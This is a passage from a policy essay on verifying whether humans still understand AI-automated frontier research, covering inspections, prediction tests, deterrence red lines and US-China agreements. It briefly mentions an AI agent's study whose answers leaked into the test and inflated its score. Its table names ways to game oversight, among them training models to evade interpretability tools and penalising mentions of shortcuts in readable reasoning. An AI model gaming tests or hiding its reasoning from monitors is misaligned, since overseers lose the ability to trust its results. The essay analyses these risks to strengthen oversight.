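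Beating a coin flip is too easy a test, however. An informed outsider who knew nothing about the particular method might get 70 percent right from general experience, and would then get at least 16 out of 20 right about 24 percent of the time. With 100 variations, the outsider's chance of getting at least 80 right would fall to about 2 percent, but 100 experiments would cost more to run.

It is also unclear what score people should be able to reach. Chan and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wen and others in which AI systems and human experts predicted which of two research ideas would do better in tests. In one comparison, the AI was right 64 percent of the time and the experts 49 percent, about the same as guessing. The experts were judging other people's ideas, and a team should know its own method better. Still, if a red line required accurate predictions, many human-led projects could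 fail that requirement.

A team might also cheat by secretly running the experiments first. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the variations on the day of the test. Some researchers may predict well from long experience without being able to say why. They couldn't give a full explanation, but they would at least have some idea of when to expect trouble.

### Repeating a frontier training run

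All of these experiments were small. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for being cheap to train, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours in 2024, over 900 times as many as Epoch AI gave each agent.

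Inspectors won't repeat a change at full scale to confirm one result, because doing so would cost a billion dollars, tie up chips for months and reveal the method. They could instead repeat it on models of several smaller sizes and check whether its effect follows a steady trend, as laboratories already do to test ideas. But some problems may appear only in the largest model, where nobody has repeated the experiment.

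Inspectors could also repeat small pieces of the real run. Suppose the laboratory saves the model's weights at 1,000 points during training. Inspectors choose 20 of the intervals between saves at random, rerun the recorded method on each, and check that the result is close to the next saved weights. The match won't be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. For a billion-dollar run, this would cost roughly $20 million. The inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of noticing if the laboratory departed from its recorded method in 10 percent of the intervals, but only an 18 percent chance if it did so in 1 percent.

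Reproducing a result would confirm what the laboratory did, which is valuable if a rival suspects its records are false. But it wouldn't show whether anyone knew why the changes worked.

### Should reproduction by another AI count?

AI could do most of this checking much more cheaply than people, and a recent experiment gives some idea of when to trust it. Maier (2026) reports that in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents share their work for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, reviewed one another and started a journal.

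The AI agents were good at checking numbers when they could use the code and saved results. In their audits, they recomputed headline findings from the saved output and confirmed every one they tested. The journal's AI editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that the answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 92 to 65 percent.

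Agents that read only the text did far worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were very little help in identifying sound drafts. When another editor turned 156 major criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion. The agents also interpreted results poorly. In 68 percent of 552 abstracts reporting that an experiment had found no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed.

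About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and many shared blind spots. Two independent checkers that each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent, but two copies of the same model may miss the same 20 percent. An AI that checks a successor system should therefore come from a different developer where possible and always run the code.

On those conditions, there is a good case for counting a rerun or rebuild by another AI. It is evidence about whether the result is real, like a machine-checked proof, though less certain. It should not count as evidence that people understand the result, for the same reason AI reviews shouldn't count towards review coverage. In a prediction test, the responsible people must make the predictions themselves, but an AI could run the experiments and score the answers.

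### The indicators side by side

Few of the possible indicators have a proposed threshold, and the numerical thresholds come mostly from companies' rules about speed. States would need to know what values are normal before choosing a limit. They would learn this from a few years of the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend.

| Indicator | What it measures | How a laboratory could game it | Access inspectors need | Proposed threshold |
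|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research automated | How much of the work AI leads | Split or relabel tasks | Task records, staff | Full autonomy (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| Speed of progress | Pace compared with an earlier period | Choose a flattering baseline | Benchmark results, internal experiments | Twice the earlier pace (Anthropic); a generation in a fifth of the 2024 time (OpenAI) |
| Review coverage | Share of AI-produced changes that a person examined | Combine changes, approve them unread | Review logs | None |
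| Flaws planted in reviews | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Warn the reviewers | Ability to insert changes unnoticed | None |
| Comprehension audit | Whether responsible people can explain the work | Cram, hide projects | Staff, code, results, decision records | One critical gap fails a team; none for a state's response |
| Interpretability tools | What changed inside the model | Train the model to evade the tools | Weights before and after, ideally training data | None |
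| Readable reasoning | Whether the model mentions its shortcuts | Penalise the mentions | Transcripts, training set-up | None |
| Rerun | Whether the code produces the reported number | Save the luckiest random numbers | Code, data, chips | None |
| Rebuild | Whether the description contains what matters | Use the agent that invented the method | Written method, skilled staff or AI, chips | None |
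| Prediction | Whether people know when the result will hold | Run the experiments secretly beforehand | Staff, chips for new experiments | None |

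## Could a rival state verify the line and act on it?

Nearly every useful test of whether humans understand an AI-built system requires access to the laboratory's staff, code or models, and a rival state normally has none of these. The red line would therefore depend on how much the rival could find out from outside, and on what it could reasonably do with incomplete evidence.

### What makes a red line hold

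In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling imagines telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, reasoning that he isn't "in" the water yet. Then he stands up, which gets no more of him wet, and soon he is wading. No single step is bad enough to punish. States do the same with "salami tactics", taking what they want in small steps.

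Schelling argues that some commitments work only if they are not matters of degree. A country can call its homeland inviolate only if it knows exactly what counts as homeland. He applies the same idea to poison gas. Two enemies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom.

The political scientist Daniel Altman (2015) found that states gain territory far more often by taking it than by threatening the owner until it gives way. A challenger looks for a grey area in the other side's red line, takes what it can there, and leaves the other side to decide whether to start a war over it. Two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

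Altman's theory identifies four weaknesses in red lines, and arms control offers examples of them:

- A line is arbitrary if nothing sets it apart from the points on either side. A limit of 50 missiles is arbitrary in this sense, while a limit of zero is not.
- A line is imprecise if nobody knows exactly where it is. Obama's warning to Syria was about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons, which left it unclear whether the small attacks of early 2013 counted.
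- A line is incomplete if there is a way around it. In 2012, Israel's prime minister drew a line at roughly one bomb's worth of medium-enriched uranium. Iran kept its stockpile below that amount but installed thousands more centrifuges.
- A line is unverifiable if other states can't tell who has crossed it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and ran a huge secret programme anyway. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

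Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to draw the line. In his view, governments have tended since the Cold War to focus on things they can count rather than on the harder question of what the other side wants. An automation percentage would be easy to adopt for the same reason.

### Scoring the two criteria

| Weakness | Automation criterion | Comprehension criterion |
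|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Yes at 50 or 80 percent, no at full autonomy | No for a single method, yes for a whole laboratory |
| Imprecise | Yes, because the figure depends on what counts as a task | Yes, because the result depends on the examiners' judgement |
| Incomplete | Misses Laboratory B | Misses Laboratory A |
| Unverifiable from outside | Partly, since outsiders can estimate computing and staff | Almost entirely |

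"Nobody here can explain this method" is a fairly natural line, like the rule of "no gas" in war. But a large laboratory will always have a few contributions that somebody fails to explain, so states would have to decide how many failures to tolerate. That number would be as arbitrary as a limit of 50 percent automation.

A laboratory could also cross a comprehension line gradually, through steps that each seem too small to be worth an international crisis. B might adopt one opaque method, describe it as an exception, and adopt a second when nothing goes wrong. After several generations, its models could depend on six methods that nobody understands.

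*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of territorial expansion, identifies five conditions that make it attractive to advance in small steps, and all of them seem to apply here. Retaliation is dangerous when the other state has nuclear weapons. Reversal is unlikely, because a laboratory can't unlearn what its models have discovered. Each step is easy to take in private. The advancing state can calm fears about what comes next by describing the method as one more software tool. Further gains are always available, because the next model will be better.

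The comprehension criterion compares worst with other possible red lines on verification. A rival state would have several rough outside clues to how automated a laboratory is, but hardly any to what its researchers understand.

### What critics of AI deterrence say about unclear lines

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests Hendrycks and his co-authors' scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern the threat. The deterring state must be able and willing to carry it out, the harm must outweigh what the other side stands to gain, and the other side must respond to expected harms and gains.

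A line at fully automated research does badly on the first three conditions. Each new model speeds up research a little more, so there may be no clear moment when a laboratory crosses the line. The abilities that make a model good at research also come as models get better at programming in general, so a company may cross the line without aiming to.

MIRI also argues that the scheme is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need inspectors to detect. It could threaten other targets, such as unrelated industries, but this would amount to blackmail, and it would have to be very suspicious of anything it learned that way. MIRI therefore prefers earlier lines that outsiders can see, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres.

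Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the lack of a clear red line among the reasons China might never attack American artificial superintelligence (ASI) projects. The United States could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that no single step would prompt China to act. Delaney draws on critics at the think tank RAND, at MIRI and at his own Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

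He also gives two replies. The first, which Hendrycks and Khoja also make, is that vague lines can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever fire. The second is that a state can show where its line is by escalating slowly, starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate.

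The aircraft example supports an automation line better than a comprehension line. When a jet crosses a border, both governments can see it on radar, and only the response is in doubt. If a laboratory stops understanding its own work, the rival may not know, and the laboratory's own government may not either, so a cyberattack in response might seem unprovoked.

Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He thinks any resulting standoff could last only with good verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

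### What a rival can learn from outside

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues sorted ten ways of verifying AI agreements by how much cooperation they require. Satellite images, power consumption, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers require little or none.

Satellites can help find large data centres because they can see the substations and cooling equipment these sites need. If each chip and its share of the cooling use about 1.5 kilowatts, a 300-megawatt site holds roughly 200,000 chips. But an analyst can't tell from a photograph whether the operator is using those chips to answer customers' questions or to run research agents.

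Espionage would help more. Delaney doubts that American companies' security is good enough to stop China from following technical developments inside them. Stolen code would often show which changes an AI agent had made, and stolen financial records would show spending on computing and staff. A rival could use these to estimate how automated the laboratory was, though probably with a wide margin of error.

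Delaney suggests that people who favour mutual deterrence should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see their work. This conflicts with the common recommendation to protect critical AI software from theft, and the weaker security would also let criminals in.

Understanding leaves fewer traces. Spies could copy the code of B's opaque method without learning whether anyone at B can explain it. The best clues would be statements, such as a lead researcher's message asking whether anyone knows why the method works, or employees' public admissions that they no longer read much code.

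Such clues are weak evidence. Imagine that a rival's analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a laboratory has lost track of its research, and then intercept a worried message. They believe they would find a message like this at 40 percent of laboratories that had lost track and at 20 percent of those that hadn't, since researchers everywhere complain. Their new estimate is

*(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 46%*

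The message has made them more suspicious, but they are still slightly more likely to be wrong than right if they accuse the laboratory.

### What the other state chooses to reveal

If a government chooses which review logs, audit grades or incident reports to give its rival, even honest records can mislead, because it could leave out the worst project. The rival would do better to choose the sample itself from a full list of projects, and to compare that list with what it knows about the government's computing capacity. If a site has 200,000 chips and the listed projects account for only half of them, the government would need to explain what the rest are for.

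Whistleblowers may be more useful for a comprehension line than for most arms control, because the evidence is what researchers do or don't understand. A researcher at B knows whether her team could explain the method. But she may not know whether a colleague elsewhere could, and she may have a grudge. She would also take a serious risk if her government treated a report to a foreign inspector as espionage, so an agreement would have to protect such reports explicitly.

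RAND's Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI using six largely independent approaches. Some use security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Engineers had yet to build or properly test many of these tools.

The chip-based methods would mainly show what the computers did. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a design that resembles the partial reruns described earlier, except that the chips themselves occasionally save the weights. It could enforce a cap on computing or expose a secret training run, but it could not show whether anyone understood the run, so the most developed verification proposals help least with the comprehension criterion.

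### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Inspectors with full access could hold the kind of oral examination Bodkin and colleagues propose. Similar interviews between hostile states have gone badly. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors had the right to question Iraqi weapons scientists without officials present. By early March, according to their head, Hans Blix, they had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The inspectors could not easily tell whether the others were hiding something or were afraid of their own government.

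A frontier researcher would probably have less to fear than an Iraqi scientist did. The more basic difficulty is that the examination requires the laboratory to reveal what it most wants to hide.

Arms inspectors can often verify compliance without learning how to build the weapon. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and confirmed that no banned missile came out by checking what left through the gate. But an examiner testing whether a state understands an AI-built system may need to ask why a training method works, and a good answer teaches the examiner the method. The most valuable part may fit into one sentence, and its disclosure can't be undone.

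So the better a team understands its work, the more it gives away by proving that it does. Laboratory A, which meets the criterion because its staff can explain everything, would have to teach its rival how to do frontier research. Laboratory B would also have to show the code of its opaque method, but it would give away less because its staff could explain little of it.

One possible remedy is to use neutral auditors from a country with no frontier laboratory, who would promise not to work for one for several years. But states can disagree about who is neutral. After the Korean War, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia supervised the armistice. In 1956 the American-led command ended their inspections in the South, accusing the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections in the North. Qualified auditors are also scarce everywhere, and would be even scarcer in countries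 without a frontier laboratory.

The auditors could send the rival only a redacted report, perhaps telling it that they examined 44 contributions and that three failed. This protects the method, but a rival that distrusts the auditors can't tell whether the examination was demanding or easy. The rival could ask to include some people who don't know the work and check that the auditors fail them, though it would then need someone inside to make sure the laboratory hadn't briefed those people.

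Sealed records would allow a fuller check later. When a team approves a change, it writes down its explanation, and the laboratory publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but changing even one word of the document would produce a different hash. After a year, when competitors have probably found the method themselves, the laboratory opens the record and examiners judge the explanation.

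This stops a team from making up its explanation afterwards, as long as the hash function is secure. But an AI agent could still have written the explanation, and a year may be too long to wait. A laboratory that builds a new generation every three months would have used the method in four generations before anyone checked.

Another remedy could borrow from nuclear verification. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on an "information barrier", which measures the radiation from a closed container but shows the inspector only a green or red light. In a similar prediction test, researchers would predict the outcomes of new experiments, a sealed computer in the laboratory would run the experiments, and the rival would see only how many predictions were right.

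Choosing good experiments is difficult because it requires knowing the method. The two states could agree on an AI examiner, check it together, run it on the sealed computer to choose the experiments, and wipe it afterwards. Nobody has shown that this would work between rivals, and a laboratory with the strongest AI in the world might fool the examiner or smuggle the right answers to its staff. But of these remedies, only this one would give a rival a fairly direct test of understanding without revealing the method.

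### Reasons to hide, accuse and coach

A state whose laboratory fails has a strong reason to hide it. Let slowing down cost 10 points, and let getting caught hiding a failure cost 50. Concealment then pays whenever

*chance of getting caught × 50 < 10*

which means a chance below 20 percent. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 10 percent, so a harsh penalty can partly make up for weak inspection. But the penalty should fall on concealment and not on failure. If a state that reports its own failure faces sanctions anyway, it loses little more by lying. The comprehension line sketched earlier avoids this by letting a laboratory pause and close the gap first.

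The rival has the opposite temptation, to accuse too readily, because an accusation is easy to make and a three-month pause at a competitor's best laboratory is very valuable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but three-quarters of the executive council can stop it within 12 hours if they consider the request frivolous or abusive. As of 2025, no member had ever demanded one. States may find the accusation too hostile, so underuse may be as much of a problem as abuse.

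An accused laboratory could defend itself more easily than Iraq could before the 2003 invasion. Its researchers would have to show that they understand the system, which they can do by answering examiners' questions. Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons, which is nearly impossible, and the United States invaded to remove stockpiles that did not exist. The researchers' answers would help only if the accuser accepted the examiners' verdict.

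A laboratory that expects to fail the examination can slow its agents, choose simpler methods or coach its staff. Slowing the agents gives people time to read their work, and simpler methods are easier to explain, so both produce real understanding, but progress is slower or the model somewhat weaker. Coaching may take only a few weeks, but it prepares staff to answer the examiners' questions without giving them a lasting understanding of the system.

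A regulator would try to catch the coaching within its own country, but in an agreement between states, the laboratory's government has a reason to help with it. At the 2014 Winter Olympics, the Russian drug-testing laboratory swapped athletes' samples to protect the athletes. A national AI regulator could similarly coach a favoured laboratory for foreign examiners, so an agreement shouldn't rely on national audits alone.

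### What "human control" has meant between states

Governments have tried before to agree on how much a person must contribute to a dangerous decision. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014, and many campaigners wanted a rule requiring "meaningful human control". By 2025, the talks had produced neither a binding rule nor an agreed definition of the phrase. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

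China supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018 but defined them very narrowly. The ban would cover only lethal weapons that work without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A red line at "fully autonomous" AI research is also too narrow, because a laboratory can avoid crossing it by keeping one person to approve the results.

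States have agreed more on human control of nuclear weapons. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul attended by officials from nearly 100 countries adopted a non-binding text on keeping human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

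The bilateral wording covers only the final decision. If an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president orders a launch with no way to check the report, the president still controls the decision. Laboratory B's staff control their opaque training method in the same limited sense.

The promise also required both countries to give up very little. Nobody was worried that either was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). A promise not to use opaque training methods would require them to give up much more, because laboratories want to use those methods.

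Little detailed work followed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, noted in May that China had raised AI when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but that no further discussions had taken place. It recommended moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts, who would have to write the missing definitions.

The understanding from Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and even less exact. In one sentence that AsiaOne quotes, Bessent refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first phrase would cover an AI system that chooses a supply route, while the second might leave out a small drone strike. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

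No inspector checks compliance with either the 2024 statement or the 2026 understanding. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the AI dialogue and incident channel the two countries announced in September also have no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidental war less likely.

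These precedents therefore only weakly support a red line. They show that rivals will endorse human control when the wording is vague and nobody checks compliance. A comprehension criterion would define much more precisely what the human has to contribute, which makes it more useful and probably harder to agree on.

### Three ways to use the criterion

States could use the comprehension criterion to decide when to attack, when to ask for an inspection or consultation, or whether to accept another state's automated research. These uses require very different amounts of evidence.

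If a response costs *c* whether or not the rival has crossed the line, and prevents harm *b* if it has, then responding makes sense when the chance that it has crossed is greater than

*c / b*

Suppose an attack causes 80 points of harm, mostly because it may start a war, and prevents 100 points if the rival has crossed the line. The state should then be more than 80 percent sure of the violation before attacking. If requesting consultation causes 1 point of harm and prevents 20, it makes sense whenever the state is more than 5 percent sure. These values are invented, but a state whose analysts were 46 percent sure after intercepting a message would have good reason to request consultation but not to attack.

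An attack would also do little to solve the problem. MIRI points out that developers can restore an earlier saved version after sabotage. It adds that even Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The MIRI essay also describes war games in which each side's covert sabotage slowed the other's AI projects but didn't stop them. If a rival damaged B's data centre, B's staff would understand their opaque method no better afterwards, and might take more shortcuts to catch up. The rival would not attack laboratory A, however close A came to a decisive advantage.

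Consultation suits B's case better. A rival that heard about the opaque method could ask B's government what the laboratory knew about it and what it planned to do. That government might be hearing of the problem for the first time and have its own reasons to worry. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a similar exchange for military technology, in which one country shares its assessment of a particular AI system and the other comments on or corrects it.

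The rival could ask such a question through the incident channel if the two governments agreed that a loss of understanding counted as an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. But B's government can refuse to answer. The rival then has to drop the matter or apply pressure based on a suspicion, which brings back the circularity that MIRI describes.

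The third use would put the burden of proof on the builder. A state that wants others to tolerate heavily automated research would have to show, through examiners they accept, that its researchers understand the results. A laboratory that refused the examination would get no certificate, so secrecy would work against the state. Other states would only need to check whether the laboratory had a certificate, instead of detecting a loss of understanding from outside.

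| Use | Laboratory A (95% automated, understood) | Laboratory B (40% automated, one opaque method) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for attack | No response | Sabotage delays the work but explains nothing |
| Trigger for inspection or consultation | No response | Must explain or drop the method, if its government cooperates |
| Condition for approval | Passes, but reveals some of its methods | Fails until it can explain the method, if the condition applies to it |

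The condition that triggers the examination should depend on something that outsiders can see and B can't avoid, such as having enough chips to train a frontier model. If states examined only laboratories that had automated more than half of their research, A would have to take the examination and would pass, while B, at 40 percent, would never have to take it.

Under this arrangement, intelligence agencies could look for large data centres and check whether each belongs to a certified laboratory. They wouldn't have to judge whether researchers understand a training method, which they can't see. A rival state would be justified in urgently asking about an uncertified site with 200,000 chips, even if nobody outside knew what the chips were for. A government could still hide a secret project inside a certified data centre, so inspectors would also have to account for how the laboratory used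 its chips.
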